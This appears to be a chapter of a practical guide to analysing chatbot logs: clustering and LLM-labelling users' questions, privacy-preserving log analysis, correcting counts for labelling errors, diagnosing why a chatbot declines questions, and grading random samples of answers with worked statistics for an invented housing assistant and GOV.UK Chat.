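1. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, much as a retrieval-augmented chatbot does before it searches.
2. Dimension reduction shortens the lists while trying to keep similar questions close together. This makes grouping easier, because with hundreds of numbers per question most questions are about equally far apart.
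3. Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions, where many questions lie close together, and makes each one a cluster. It leaves isolated questions ungrouped and marks them as noise.
4. A person or a language model reads some questions from each cluster and gives it a name.

In *An Approach for Ex-Post-Facto Analysis of Knowledge Graph-Driven Chatbots*, Jalota, Trivedi and colleagues clustered users' questions from two years of logs, up to July 2019. The logs held 30,263 user messages to a chatbot that answered factual questions from DBpedia, a public database extracted from Wikipedia. Before clustering, the researchers replaced names with types, so that "Who is Emmanuel Macron?" became "Who is Person?" and was grouped with other questions of the same form. The tool they used for this was unreliable, recognising 69% of the people and 46% of the places in a sample of questions that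 the chatbot had got wrong.

They then tried two kinds of embedding, one of only a key pair of words, such as "give" and "history" in "give the German history", and one of the whole message. With a minimum of 25 messages per cluster, they got 35 clusters from word pairs and 33 from whole messages. An earlier attempt, made without putting the numbers on a common scale, had classified most of the messages as noise.

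The number of clusters is therefore partly the analyst's choice. In *Conversations with Andrea* (2025), a study of what museum visitors asked a robot, the researchers chose 15 topics after trying several numbers. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) describes a more systematic method, in which the software starts with a maximum number of clusters and uses a language model to identify which ones to merge.

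Some systems instead use k-means clustering, in which the analyst sets the number of clusters and the software assigns each question to the nearest one. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) preferred k-means for Anthropic's log analysis system because conversations rarely form distinct groups. But k-means has no noise category, so it puts even the most unusual questions in a cluster.

Clustering identifies the subject of users' questions better than their purpose. When Wan and colleagues compared methods on Bing Copilot conversations, some embedding-based clusters produced accurate labels for the subject but poor ones for what users wanted. In a housing log, "How long do I have to appeal?" and "Do you think I'd win my appeal?" would probably be put in the same cluster because they share most of their vocabulary.

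*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of cluster quality that a small team could run with colleagues as judges. In the first, the judge sees five conversations from one cluster and one from elsewhere, and picks the odd one out. In the second, the judge reads several cluster descriptions and decides which one a set of conversations came from. A cluster can pass the first test and fail the second if its conversations belong together but its description is misleading.

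Even with good clusters, evaluators still need to read a sample of messages. Jalota and colleagues read 2,000 random messages and classed 12.6% as "banter" outside the chatbot's purpose. Their example, "united states president", looks more like a search for a fact. They also concluded that users treated the chatbot as a search engine and that it should support keyword queries, so a codebook rule for keywords might have moved some of the banter into factual questions. Grammar-based rules classified only 3.3% of another 5,000 messages as complex questions, such as a request for women born in a certain country during the 19th century. This was useful to know because researchers were then putting much effort into answering complex questions, while this chatbot often failed on simple ones.

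### Labelling with a language model

Once people can apply a codebook consistently, a language model can use it to label the rest of the log. The model's instructions contain the codebook's definitions and examples, the user's question, any earlier messages and a fixed list of labels, including "none of these". Asking about subject, purpose, scope and risk separately is safer because the team can then test and correct each label on its own. The team then compares the model's labels with people's labels on a sample that was not used to write the instructions.

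Agreement between people is a benchmark for a model's labels. In the Bing Copilot study, GPT-4, a 2023 model, agreed with the human majority with a kappa of 0.572 when labelling purpose and 0.695 when labelling subject, both slightly higher than the agreement between people. The paper also reports that GPT-4's subject labels were 63.8% accurate against human labels. Kappa can't exceed the raw agreement it is calculated from, so the 0.695 and the 63.8% can't both describe the same set of labels. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but if the human labellers disagree about what a category means, a better model won't resolve the disagreement.

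GPT-4 did much worse when it could give several labels to one conversation. It applied every category that seemed relevant, while people were more selective. For subject labels, agreement among people had a kappa of 0.467, but agreement between GPT-4 and the human consensus had a kappa of 0.102. A team can limit this by asking for one main subject and allowing a second only when the user clearly asks about two things.

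TnT-LLM also uses language models to write the categories. A model summarises each conversation in about 20 words, drafts categories from the first batch of summaries, and revises the list with each further batch. In most comparisons, people judged the resulting labels more accurate than those from clustering. Wan and colleagues still edited the categories by hand for clarity before using them to label conversations.

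For very large logs, they trained simpler software on GPT-4's labels. On English conversations it was about as accurate as GPT-4 (65.8% against 65.5% when labelling purpose) and much cheaper to run. Dar describes an even cheaper option, searching for fixed patterns of text, which works when people use predictable words but misses everything phrased differently. A language model handles varied phrasing better, but it has to be run again each time the codebook changes. At the invented housing office's 10,000 questions a month, that rarely costs much.

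### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies with millions of users have another reason to automate, since they don't want employees reading private conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that automated tools categorised the messages in its study and that the researchers read none of them.

Anthropic built Clio for the same purpose. A model summarises each conversation without private details, k-means groups the summaries, and a model names each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

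Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects in the correct one of 20 broad categories. A language model had written those conversations to fit the categories, so real ones are probably harder to sort. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments from real use and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Its summaries of conversations were accurate in 96% of 200 cases. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the requests.

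However, discarding small groups does not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues cite research that extracted private information from such systems. *Urania* (2025) added a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. A number called epsilon sets the limit. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, apart from a tiny allowance. This factor is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1 and 2.7 when it is 1. When epsilon is 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study what people ask Google's image generator to make.

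CALLIOPE, also from Google, doesn't use embeddings. A language model writes keywords for each conversation, and the software counts them, adds random noise to the counts and drops the rare keywords. The model then proposes categories from the remaining keywords and assigns conversations to them. In tests on public text collections, judges matched conversations to CALLIOPE's cluster descriptions more successfully than to Urania's, but the two systems did about equally well when judges had to find the odd one out. On a collection of more than a million short requests, CALLIOPE cost about $175 to run and Urania about $40.

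CALLIOPE's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so a user with dozens of them gets less protection. Stronger privacy also leaves fewer keywords. In the extreme case, none remain, and the model proposes categories from general knowledge alone.

Labels are also harder to check if nobody reads the conversations. Shao and colleagues developed their definitions on public conversations with other chatbots and received only grouped results from Claude, so they could not compare the model's labels with their own reading of the Claude conversations. A housing office whose staff are allowed to read a redacted sample should use it to check the labels. The office needs formal privacy guarantees mainly when it publishes detailed results.

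### Correcting a count for labelling errors

Even a good labeller, human or machine, gives a biased count if its errors in one direction outnumber those in the other. Suppose that a language model labels 20% of the invented housing assistant's questions as "benefits". In a sample that people have also labelled, the model finds 85% of the true benefits questions (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity). The 20% consists of true cases that the model found and other questions that it labelled by mistake:

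labelled share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 18.75%

The model labeled 2,000 of the month's 10,000 questions as being about benefits, but the actual number is about 1,875. The total is only slightly too high because the model missed about 281 benefits questions and wrongly included about 406 others, and these errors mostly cancel out. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify the mislabeled questions, so about one in five of the 2,000 will be irrelevant to anyone reading them to decide what to write about benefits.

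The distortion is much greater for rare subjects. If only 1% of questions were about fire safety, a model with the same error rates would apply that label to 5.8% of all questions, and most of those labels would be wrong. If it applied the label to fewer than 5%, the formula would give a negative share. That would mean that the error rates measured in the sample don't hold for the whole log, or that chance variation is larger than the share being estimated.

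Small errors in the measured rates also change the corrected share noticeably. If the specificity for benefits were 93% instead of 95%, the share would be 16.7%, and at 97% it would be 20.7%. The office should therefore report a range and label enough questions by hand to keep it narrow.

Studies that use language models as labellers should publish the error rates readers need for this calculation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports its model's false negative and false positive rates against the majority of human labellers. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives sensitivity and specificity. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because it doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms.

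Error rates measured on one group of users may not apply to another. In the Bing Copilot study, one of the simpler classifiers matched GPT-4's purpose labels for 75% of English conversations but 62% of those in other languages. The housing office should check a sample in each language its tenants use. It also needs to measure the error rates again whenever it changes the model or the codebook.

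## What unanswered questions reveal

The invented housing assistant declined 1,500 of the 10,000 questions it received in one month. Many chatbot products list declined questions in a separate report, which organisations use to decide what to write next. Adobe's *Unanswered questions*, the documentation for one such report, calls questions that recur "strong candidates for new indexed content". That advice is sound only if the content is missing, and a chatbot can also decline a question that its documents already answer or one that it was never meant to handle. The list also omits questions that the chatbot answered wrongly when it should have declined them.

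### How a chatbot comes to decline

An intent-based chatbot sends its "did not understand" message when none of its topics matches the user's message well enough to reach a threshold set by the developers. The simplest chatbots look for particular words, so a single typing error can prevent them from recognizing a message.

A retrieval-augmented chatbot can decline a question at most of the steps in producing an answer. The router, which sorts questions by type, may reject it, the search may find nothing close enough in meaning, or the language model may respond that the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. *Marcel* (Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for applicants to Marburg University. Its instructions tell the model to use only the supplied documents and to apologise if they don't contain the answer.

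Safety filters can also block a question or an answer. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes how GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to check each draft answer against a numbered set of rules and return the numbers of any the draft breaks. Those numbers are worth saving because they show whether a single strict rule is causing most of the refusals.

Some products record a reason whenever they decline to answer. Google Cloud's *Class AnswerSkippedReason (0.18.0)* lists codes for several reasons, including small talk, attempts to trick the system, policy violations, unclear intent and answers with too little support in the sources. These codes describe what happened in the software, which may not be the underlying cause. For instance, the "out of domain" code applies when the search returns no highly relevant results. A housing chatbot that used it would give the same code to a question about tax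 returns, which is outside its scope, and to a question about keeping pets, which the office had forgotten to cover.

### Why a falling decline rate can be bad news

Suppose the invented housing assistant answers only when its best match scores at least 0.60. "Can my boyfriend move in?" scores 0.52 against the correct page, on adding someone to a tenancy. "Can I keep a snake?" scores 0.56 against the wrong page, on pest control. The assistant declines both questions. If the office lowers the threshold to 0.50, the assistant answers both and its decline rate falls, but it answers the snake question with guidance on pest control. No threshold would admit the correct match and exclude the wrong one, because the wrong one has the higher score.

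Trienes and colleagues measured a similar trade-off between language models. They collected 95 questions from six months of student emails to the university's support offices. The university's web pages contained the answers to 76 of them but not to the other 19. They asked each model every question three times and recorded how often it attempted an answer. The last two rows of this table follow from their percentages.

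| | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions attempted | 44% | 88% | 88% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 91% | 56% | 68% |
| All questions declined | 63% | 21% | 23% |
| Unanswerable questions attempted, out of 19 | about 2 | about 8 | about 6 |

A manager who saw only the overall decline rates would choose the smaller Gemma model, even though it attempted about eight questions that the documents couldn't answer. The larger Gemma model attempted as many of the answerable questions and fewer of the unanswerable ones. A better model can therefore ease the trade-off between attempting answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones, which lowering a threshold can't do. However, the differences are based on only 19 unanswerable questions, and an attempt at an answerable question may still be wrong.

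Better search also helps a model decline unanswerable questions. With a simulated perfect search, the larger Gemma model declined 93% of them instead of 68%. Irrelevant passages had apparently made it more likely to answer.

A rising decline rate can therefore be an improvement. *Implementation of Anxiety UK's Ask Anxia Chatbot Service* (Collins, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that a British mental health charity launched in July 2021. It looked for particular words and sent one of 315 prewritten replies. At first it had no reply for questions it couldn't answer, so it sent poorly matched ones. For example, a user who asked about joining the charity might get a link for joining a webinar. In September 2021 the charity added a message saying that the chatbot was not sure how to answer and suggesting the website's search bar or the staff.

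Each week the charity's staff graded a sample of replies as good, okay, bad or "puzzled", which meant the chatbot had declined to answer. From May 2022 the share of puzzled replies rose while the shares of bad and okay ones fell. Collins and colleagues count this as progress and credit the staff's continual adjustments. They reason that someone who knows the chatbot can't answer can rephrase or go elsewhere, while an irrelevant reply may drive them away. That seems right for a service whose users may be distressed, although a puzzled reply is still a failure if the charity had a suitable answer on file.

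### Five causes and their remedies

Most declined questions have one of five causes:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | The chatbot is not meant to answer it | Say so plainly and name the right service |
| Content missing | A thorough search of the documents finds no answer | Get the answer from the staff responsible and publish it |
| Content present but not found | A person can find the answer in the documents | Improve the search, or add users' wording to the page |
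| Wording unclear | A human reader can't tell what the user wants either | Ask a clarifying question |
| Technical fault | The log shows an error, or many questions failed at the same moment | Repair the software |

The hardest of these to tell apart are missing content and content that the search overlooked, because the user sees the same apology. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, automated the distinction for a chatbot that supports users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. For each failure, their software checks whether the passages that the chatbot retrieved were enough to answer the question. It then checks whether the answer exists anywhere in the documents:

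- If the retrieved passages were enough, the fault lies in how the chatbot used them.
- If they were not enough but the documents contain the answer, the search failed.
- If the documents don't contain the answer, the content is missing.

The check on retrieval uses only the search the chatbot ran, while the check on the documents may reword the question and search much further. The document check also breaks complex questions into the separate facts an answer would need. Jiang and colleagues hide the chatbot's reply during both checks so that a badly written answer doesn't count against the search.

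The researchers applied the method to 2,174 exchanges. The share of failures that the software could not assign to any cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%, though some of the assigned causes may be wrong. On 150 exchanges that three experts had also diagnosed, the software's diagnosis matched theirs on 108 at first and on 123 after the researchers revised its rules and instructions. Because 18% still differed, a person should confirm a diagnosis before anyone spends much time rewriting pages.

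A small team can run the same two checks by hand. The first requires only the documents that the chatbot retrieved for each declined question, which Adobe's report includes. The second works better if the reader searches in several ways, because the answer to a question about a "boyfriend" may be on a housing page that mentions only "additional household members".

Technical faults are worth ruling out before either check, because the search may return nothing during an outage, which looks exactly like missing content. Argonne's software looks for failures in its services and tools first.

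#### When the content exists

Some searches failed because of how users wrote their messages. Collins and colleagues found 13 misspellings of "anxiety" in the charity's log, such as "anixety" and "anxeity", and the staff later taught the chatbot to recognise common typing errors. When a message was long, the chatbot could respond to a greeting or a passing mention instead of the main point.

Marcel's developers worked with university staff to write 36 common questions and linked each one to the relevant pages. Marcel could then match a student's question to one of those 36 instead of to the wording of an official page. This raised the share of relevant pages among the first five results from 50% to 77%. However, someone has to maintain the list, and it will help less with unusual questions. GDS avoids fixes for specific queries because GOV.UK Chat covers too many subjects, and it requires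 every improvement to work across all of its guidance.

In other cases, the search finds the right pages and the chatbot still declines to answer. When Trienes and colleagues gave the larger Gemma model the right pages, it attempted only 91% of the answerable questions. These cases call for a different model or clearer instructions rather than a new page or a better search.

#### When the wording is unclear

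The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat ask for clarification after some users of the web trial got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions. *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, which draws on 200 real question-answer pairs, lists asking clarifying questions before trying to answer as its first recommendation. GDS now says the chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. In May 2026, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* reported that performance since the app release had matched that of the recent pilot.

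At an answer rate of 88%, about one in eight in-scope questions still gets no answer. GDS gives no earlier figure, so nobody outside the team can tell how much the clarifying questions contributed to that rate. The rate also depends on how GDS counts partial answers and requests for clarification that users ignore.

Clarifying questions can also be a nuisance, and Jiang and colleagues treat needless ones as a fault in the chatbot's instructions. Some questions look unclear only because the software doesn't take earlier messages into account. After a discussion of course requirements, one user of Marcel wrote "what about Efficient Algorithms". The search often returned irrelevant documents for follow-ups like this. Users shouldn't be asked to explain again in these cases. Trienes and colleagues suggest having the software rewrite such follow-ups as complete questions.

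#### When the content is missing

Marcel ran for two weeks at the end of an admissions cycle and served 27 users in 40 conversations. That is too few for a meaningful measure of how often it declined to answer, but the refusals still helped identify missing information. Some concerned subjects missing from the chatbot's collection of 249 pages, and others concerned subjects missing from the university's website. The website gaps affected every applicant, including those who never used the chatbot.

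Staff may know an answer that nobody has published. One of the 19 unanswerable questions in Marcel's test set was whether a student whose visa arrives late can start a semester later. The university's staff could answer it: the student can transfer the admission once, under certain conditions. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support system in which, if the answer is already in the documents, an editor identifies the passage that the software missed. If it isn't, the editor consults the teams responsible, clarifies the rule and writes it down.

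Anxiety UK used its log in this way for more than a year. In the week of 13 September 2021, the words "fear" and "needle" appeared much more often in users' messages, as Britain prepared to offer COVID-19 boosters and to vaccinate 12- to 15-year-olds. The charity responded by providing information about COVID-19 and the vaccines. It also wrote factsheets on anxiety around childbirth and the menopause after noticing those themes. The team studied all queries, not only those the chatbot said it did not understand. This was sensible because the chatbot often sent an irrelevant reply when it had no suitable one.

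There is some evidence that filling gaps in documentation improves later answers. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that drafts replies to support requests about a service for running experiments. The system compares each draft with the human engineer's reply to the customer, and treats any information found only in the engineer's reply as a possible gap in the documentation. Over 43 days, it handled 499 requests and found 92 gaps. For 35 of them, the system answered the original request again after the gap was filled. A panel of language models compared the old and new answers without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 25 cases.

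That test covers only requests on which the system was not highly confident initially, and it reused the request that had exposed each gap. It therefore doesn't show how well the repairs help people who phrase the request differently. The records of the repairs were also poor. The system marked all 92 gaps as fixed, most of them in one batch at the end, but only seven had a labelled change in the documentation's history.

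### Reading 150 declined questions

The invented housing office can't investigate all 1,500 declined questions, so an analyst draws 150 at random. The analyst would learn little about the rest by choosing only the most repeated ones. For each question, a housing officer decides whether it is in scope and, if so, searches the documents for an answer. The analyst then multiplies each count by ten, since the sample is a tenth of the total.

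| Finding | In the sample | Share | Estimate for all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 60 | 40% | 600 |
| In scope, answer in the documents but not found | 54 | 36% | 540 |
| In scope, no answer in the documents | 36 | 24% | 360 |

New pages would have been the wrong response to three-quarters of the questions on the list. For the 540 questions in the middle row, they could do harm, because two pages on the same rule may contradict each other when only one is updated. The office needs to check the log more closely for those questions to separate failed searches from unclear wording, strict filters and technical faults.

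By the definitions of the four outcomes, the assistant was right to decline about 960 questions, of which 600 were out of scope and 360 were ones it had no material for. It wrongly declined about 540. But the tenants who asked those 360 questions also went without an answer that the office is supposed to provide, so a correct refusal by the assistant can still be a failure of the service.

The sample can also be used to estimate the answer rate for in-scope questions. If all 8,500 answered questions were in scope, the assistant answered about 90% of the roughly 9,400 in-scope questions, compared with 85% of all questions. The in-scope rate would be slightly lower if some of the answered questions were out of scope. An overall success rate can't be calculated until someone has graded the answers.

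Another random sample of 150 would have given somewhat different counts, and the true number of questions without content could plausibly be between about 270 and 470. This estimate is precise enough to show that the office should work on the search as well as the content, but not to show whether a small change next month is real.

Out-of-scope questions are also worth reading. GDS found that some users of GOV.UK Chat wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot doesn't offer. GDS is now working on ways to pass users to the right department within the same interface. If many of the housing office's 600 out-of-scope questions concerned council tax, a link to the tax office would help those tenants more than an apology for not answering.

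### Questions that never reach the list

A list of unanswered questions has one main omission, the questions that the chatbot answered wrongly. In May and June 2021, Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues asked 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults to spend three to five minutes questioning an intent-based chatbot that could recognise 181 kinds of question (*The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, 2023). In the average conversation, the chatbot said "I don't understand" in 4.0% of its replies, but only 53.0% of its answers were correct.

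More than three-quarters of the participants never saw the "I don't understand" message, but fewer than one in ten had a conversation in which every answer was correct. In 12.5% of cases, on average, the chatbot had no suitable answer and gave one meant for a different question. Most errors were about subjects its developers had not yet added. For example, several people asked about a possible third round of vaccination, which was in the news at the time. Missing content therefore led to wrong answers about three times as often as it could have led to refusals, so a list of declined questions would have omitted most of the gaps.

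These people were paid survey panel members who were told to ask something, so their questions may differ from those of ordinary users. Anxiety UK's real users had a similar experience, however. Of 8,669 replies, 1,537 (17.7%) were graded "bad" and 420 (4.8%) "puzzled". The American tax agency's chatbot, by contrast, failed to recognise or inadequately answered most of the terms auditors typed.

Retrieval-augmented chatbots also hide gaps this way. In one of Masoero's examples, a customer's long-running analysis had vanished. Based on the documentation, the system suggested that another process had replaced it or that the default view was hiding it. In fact, a scheduled update had restarted the computer, and the restarted job had hit a time limit that no document mentioned. The answer was coherent and plausible, and only the engineer's reply revealed that anything was missing.

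The list also leaves out questions that people never asked. Someone who gets two useless replies about repairs may not ask about rent, and may tell the neighbours not to use the chatbot either. Other people don't know where to start. In August 2026, GDS said its next improvement to GOV.UK Chat would be to help users ask their first question, especially those with little or no experience of AI. The log can also miss questions that people did ask. GOV.UK Chat, for example, does not log a message if GDS's scan for personal data rejects it.

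Persistent users may appear several times in the list of unanswered questions for one problem, while users who give up appear only for the questions they asked before leaving. Collins and colleagues cite research on about 20,000 exchanges with a Taiwanese bank's chatbot, in which customers the chatbot hadn't helped reworded their messages, added words or repeated themselves. One tenant who tries five wordings therefore counts as much as five tenants who each try once and leave. Counting each subject once per conversation removes most of this distortion.

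Some needs never appear in the chatbot's log, so an organisation has to look elsewhere to find them. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an unrelated paper with the same title as Masoero's, proposes comparing the documents with queries, surveys and helpline conversations. A subject that people often raise but the documents barely cover is a gap, regardless of how the chatbot handled it. The paper applies this idea to a large collection of mental health material. Masoero's system also generates questions on subjects that no customer has raised, to test whether the documentation answers them.

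The housing office already has much of what it needs in its telephone notes and emails. If callers ask about damp every day but hardly anyone asks the chatbot about it, tenants with damp may prefer to speak to a person, or they may have learned not to expect an answer from the chatbot. An officer can ask the next few callers whether they tried the chatbot first.

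## Grading a sample of answers

The hypothetical housing assistant declined 15% of tenants' questions and answered the other 8,500. Only someone who knows the housing rules can tell whether an answer was right. At five minutes each, checking all the answers would take about 700 hours. Checking 400 chosen at random would take about 33 hours and give a good estimate of the share of all answers that were right.

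The graded sample also serves as a check on all other measures of quality. Ratings come only from the few users who choose to give them, and grading software makes mistakes. To find out how misleading these measures are, an analyst has to compare them with expert grades on answers chosen without regard to either. An analyst who graded only answers with a thumbs-down would find the errors that annoyed users but miss those that nobody noticed.

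### Drawing the sample

The analyst gives each of the 8,500 answers a random number, sorts the list by that number and takes the first 400. The latest 400 would cover only the last day or two of the month, though they would be easier to take. The analyst draws single answers rather than whole conversations, even though graders have to read the earlier messages anyway. Answers in one conversation often share the same error, so 400 answers from 150 conversations give a less precise estimate than 400 drawn one by one.

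The precision of the accuracy estimate depends mainly on how many answers the office grades, and hardly at all on the size of the log. If accuracy is near 78%, grading 100 answers gives an estimate within about eight percentage points, 400 within four, and 1,600 within two. Halving the margin of error requires grading four times as many answers.

A simple random sample contains few answers on rare subjects. Suppose that 850 of the 8,500 answers, or 10%, were to high-risk questions. The sample would include only about 40 of them, and the accuracy estimate for that group could be off by 15 points. The office could instead grade 200 high-risk answers and 200 others:

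| | High-risk | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the log | 850 | 7,650 | 8,500 |
| Answers graded | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Graded correct | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 280 (70%) |
| Answers that each grade represents | 4.25 | 38.25 | – |

The 70% in the last column is not the chatbot's accuracy, because half of the sample is high-risk and only a tenth of the log is. To correct this, the analyst weights each group by its share of the log:

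overall accuracy = 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 80% = 78%

This design narrows the uncertainty for high-risk answers from 15 points to about 7, but widens it for the overall figure from 4 points to 5. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their home. The analyst has to record each answer's group when drawing the sample to be able to calculate the weights. The results below assume the simple random sample.

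### What graders see and what they record

Each grader needs the question, any earlier messages, the reply and the office's current rules. The analyst should hide the user's rating and any verdict from grading software. A grader who sees a thumbs-down will look harder for a mistake, and the grades will then seem to confirm the ratings. The analyst can use row numbers to match the grades to the ratings afterwards.

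A single mark of "right" or "wrong" gives developers little to work with. A rubric, which is a written set of grading criteria, can separate four faults. Suppose that a tenant asks how long she has to appeal against a refused transfer, and the rule is 21 days from the date on the letter:

| Fault | Example of a reply | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "You have 28 days." | The limit is 21 days |
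| Omission | "You have 21 days." | She may count from the day the letter arrived |
| No support in the source | "You have 21 days from the date on the letter, but we usually accept late appeals." | No document mentions late appeals |
| Question not addressed | "To apply for a transfer, fill in the form on our website." | She has already applied |

Graders should mark each fault separately, since one reply can have several. Unsupported statements need a different mark from false ones because they may be true. The faults also need different repairs. An unsupported statement suggests a problem with the language model or its instructions, but if a reply accurately repeats an outdated rule, someone has to update the page it came from.

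The rubric also needs a rule for turning faults into an overall grade. Omissions are the hardest faults to grade because almost any short answer leaves something out. The office might mark an answer wrong for an omission only if a tenant who relied on the answer could lose money, a home or a legal right. By that rule, "You have 21 days" is wrong because what it leaves out could cause a tenant such a loss.

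Before looking for faults, the grader decides whether the chatbot should have answered the question. For example, a question about whether a tenant will win his appeal is out of scope, so if the chatbot predicted that he would, the grader puts the answer in a separate group.

Two officers should grade some of the same answers independently and calculate kappa, as they did for the codebook. If they often disagree, the accuracy figure depends on who did the grading. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it covers only the chance variation in which answers were sampled.

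### The housing assistant's results

The officers graded 312 of the 400 answers correct and 68 wrong, and judged that the assistant should have declined the other 20 questions because they were out of scope. Accuracy is 312 / 400 = 78%. Excluding those 20 would raise it to 312 / 380 = 82%, so a report should state which answers the figure covers.

A different 400 answers would have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range for a percentage:

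interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.78), n is the number graded (400) and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. The interval is 73.7% to 81.8%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same range for this sample, but it is unreliable when the sample is small or the percentage is near 0 or 100. If officers graded 20 answers on fire safety and found all of them correct, the familiar formula would give a range of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval would be 84% to 100%, which is more reasonable for only 20 answers. Its midpoint is the percentage the analyst would get after adding about two correct and two wrong answers to the sample.

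The analyst can now combine these grades with the sample of 150 declined questions to estimate what happened to all 10,000:

| Outcome | Estimated questions |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 6,630 |
| Answered wrongly | 1,445 |
| Answered, but out of scope | 425 |
| Declined, out of scope | 600 |
| Declined, answer in the documents | 540 |
| Declined, no answer in the documents | 360 |

Of the 10,000 questions, 8,975 were in scope. The assistant answered 8,075 of the in-scope questions (90.0%) and answered 6,630 correctly (73.9% of those in scope). It also declined 600 out-of-scope questions, so it handled 7,230 of the 10,000 questions properly (72.3%).

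The 72.3% leaves out the 360 questions the assistant rightly declined because the office had published no answer. Counting them as successes would raise the figure to 75.9%, but the lower figure better measures the service as a whole, since the tenants who asked those questions got no help. Because both samples are subject to chance, the 72.3% estimate has a plausible range of about 69% to 76%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the sample of 400 graded answers, so grading more answers would narrow the range faster than reading more declined questions.

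### How GDS graded GOV.UK Chat

GDS graded answers by hand in both public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, alongside other research:

| Method | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Analysis of use | 4,764 user journeys | 641 users |
| Watching people use it | 99 remote tests with five timed tasks each | 12 people |
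| Survey | 576 responses | 45 responses |
| Other | One-week diaries by 15 people; close reading of 29 conversations | 144 people's views on answers at four speeds |

In the web pilot, subject experts at HMRC, the British tax authority, helped score the accuracy of the chatbot's answers (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). The team also compared the answers with examples written by content designers (ITPro, *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*).

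GDS evaluates the chatbot on six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps to the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the chatbot deals correctly with questions that are out of scope.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
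- **Reputational safety:** the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Most of these match the faults in the housing office's rubric. Reliability is different because a team can't judge consistency from one reply and has to ask the same question several times.

The accuracy score has risen from 76%, which GDS calls its earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GDS applies to published content, and many answers that fail do so because they cover only part of the question. Some of the remaining 10% are therefore incomplete rather than false, and a more lenient rubric would give a higher score. Even if the housing assistant's 78% were a real score, it would not be comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%.

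It is unclear how the team chose the answers to grade. The 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot are almost exactly half of the 2,670 that users asked. The other half may have been out of scope, or the team may have reviewed only some of the in-scope questions. If the 90% came from a random sample of about 1,338 answers, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 88% to 92%, so chance would matter much less than how the team chose and graded the answers.

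GDS used experts and automated tools to grade answers, but it doesn't say how many grades came from each or how often two experts agreed. It also doesn't explain how assessors grade the partial answers the chatbot deliberately gives when GOV.UK has no complete one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Lloyd (2026) mentions an "independent evaluation" but doesn't describe its method.

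The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Another minister, Vallance (2024), told Parliament in a written answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence* that the prototype's answers were accurate 80% of the time when users first tested it in November 2023. This is hard to reconcile with an earliest benchmark of 76%, unless the two figures used different questions or criteria. Experts assessed both accuracy and completeness in that first test, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), but the 80% may cover only accuracy. The language model, the search and the users have also changed since then. The chatbot has probably improved a great deal, but the 14 points don't reliably measure how much.

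If the 90% accuracy and the 88% answer rate apply to the same in-scope questions, GOV.UK Chat answers about 79% of them accurately. GDS doesn't publish that figure, although it is more useful to a person with a question than either of the other two.

### Using a language model as a judge

Expert time is the main cost of grading, so many teams also use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade answers. GDS uses one to test changes during development, though it was more cautious at first. Replying to a reader of GDS's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024), a team member explained that the team had experimented with a language model as a grader, but that the published statistics came from domain experts.

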